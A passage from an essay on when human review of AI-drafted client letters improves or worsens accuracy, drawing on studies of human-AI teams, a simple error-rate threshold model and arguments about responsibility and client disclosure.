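Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, if people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. Working alone with web access, Sol was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of statements between Sol and people would still send 13.9% to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. The researchers rechecked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database, so Sol's score understates its accuracy.

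Review has more to offer for client letters than for these statements, because an adviser may know something that isn't in the client's file, and the model can be confident and wrong without it. A firm that copied this approach would have to select letters for review by type and by the client's circumstances as well as by the model's confidence. For example, a person would review any recommendation to switch annuities, however high the model's confidence.

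### Stronger models, same finished work

The best-known recent evidence against routine review comes from a Yale experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked on realistic tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models of very different strength. Experts scored the results out of seven. Each acceptable task paid $15, and a score of five or more doubled the payment, so participants had good reason to do their best.

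For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also graded each model's work without human involvement. The models' average scores ranged from roughly 3.3 to above 6, rising by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. People without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.35, and the strength of their model made no measurable difference. People using the weakest models therefore scored higher than those models did alone, but people using the strongest scored well over a point lower than the models alone.

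Merali concludes that people actively degraded the best output. But participants worked with a model themselves instead of reviewing its finished answer. Someone who asked a vague question, or pasted in only part of the task, may never have seen an answer worth six points. In that case, the loss came from using the model badly, and a person given the finished draft might have left it unchanged.

The flat trend is also less certain than it sounds, because it comes from only 13 models, whose average scores varied a good deal, and one or two unusual models could hide a moderate slope. Merali's trial registration did name grades as a main outcome, so the trend wasn't found by searching through the data. Grades also don't measure how many errors a report contains, so a polished report with one wrong figure might still score six.

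In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Reviewing a letter involves both deciding and creating. The experiments used models that are now very old, so the split by task may have changed, but AI is now the stronger partner in many more tasks.

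Newer medical trials fit this pattern. According to *AI Consilium*, a more recent synthesis found that clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, although the results varied and many studies had a risk of bias. In Everett's trial, and in an earlier one on patient care with GPT-4, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Because these results are averages, they are weak evidence of whether doctors catch an occasional dangerous mistake.

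### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers make letters worse overall if they introduce more errors than they correct. Let q be the draft error rate, d the detection rate, and r the share of sound drafts into which a reviewer puts a new error. The share of letters with an error is q without review and q(1 − d) + (1 − q)r after review. Review therefore reduces the number of flawed letters only if q is greater than r/(d + r).

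For reviewers who catch a third of errors and spoil 1% of sound drafts, that threshold is 2.9%. In the example audit of the brokerage, advisers corrected 60% of the real errors and introduced one new error into 285 sound drafts, which puts the threshold at about 0.6%:

| Drafts with an error (also the result without review) | After weak review (d = 33%, r = 1%) | After the brokerage's review (d = 60%, r = 0.35%) |
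|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the brokerage's review barely changes the number of errors, but the firm still pays for all the review time. If it applied the break-even error rate for checking time, it would stop reviewing somewhat earlier.

Hardly anyone has measured r, the rate at which reviewers introduce errors, for client letters. A firm can reduce it cheaply by rerunning the software checks after the adviser's edits, so that an adviser who changes a correct 6% to 5% gets a warning. That would lower the draft error rate below which review stops being useful, without requiring anyone to read more carefully.

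### Sending some drafts without review, or redesigning review

Some people conclude from this evidence that a firm should send some drafts unreviewed, once audits show that reviewers add nothing to them. Others conclude that poor results come from badly designed review, so the firm should fix it with the remedies above before giving up on it. They disagree partly about facts such as q and r, but each side also makes assumptions about how much harm errors cause, who is responsible and what clients have agreed to.

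Comparing numbers of errors treats them all as equally harmful, which favors the case for sending drafts unreviewed. Suppose that in 1,000 letters, advisers introduce ten mistakes that each cost $20 to fix, and stop one unsuitable annuity switch that would have cost a client $50,000. Review has added a net nine errors but prevented a net $49,800 of harm. The case for skipping review is much stronger for letters that confirm a change of address, because no such disaster is likely and the firm can reverse most mistakes, provided that a large enough sample shows the drafts are sound. But a firm that keeps review everywhere because of rare disasters is assuming that its advisers would catch them, and only audits or planted errors can test that.

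Both sides can also misuse the idea of responsibility. A brokerage is responsible for its letters whether or not an adviser reviews them, so dropping an ineffective review at least stops the firm from blaming the adviser for errors he had little chance of finding. Lawyers and doctors have less freedom to drop review because their duties are personal. Redesigning review is safer for them, but they need enough time and authority to do it properly. Otherwise, the new process will only make it seem fairer to blame them for missed errors.

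A client may accept an automatic reply about her address but expect her adviser to have read a letter about her savings, particularly if it has his name at the bottom. If the firm stops reviewing such letters, it should tell her and offer an easy way to reach a person. California has had a similar rule for healthcare since January 2025. Clinics there must tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed or certified provider read and reviewed it. If an adviser or doctor approves a message without reading it, the recipient isn't warned that nobody checked it.
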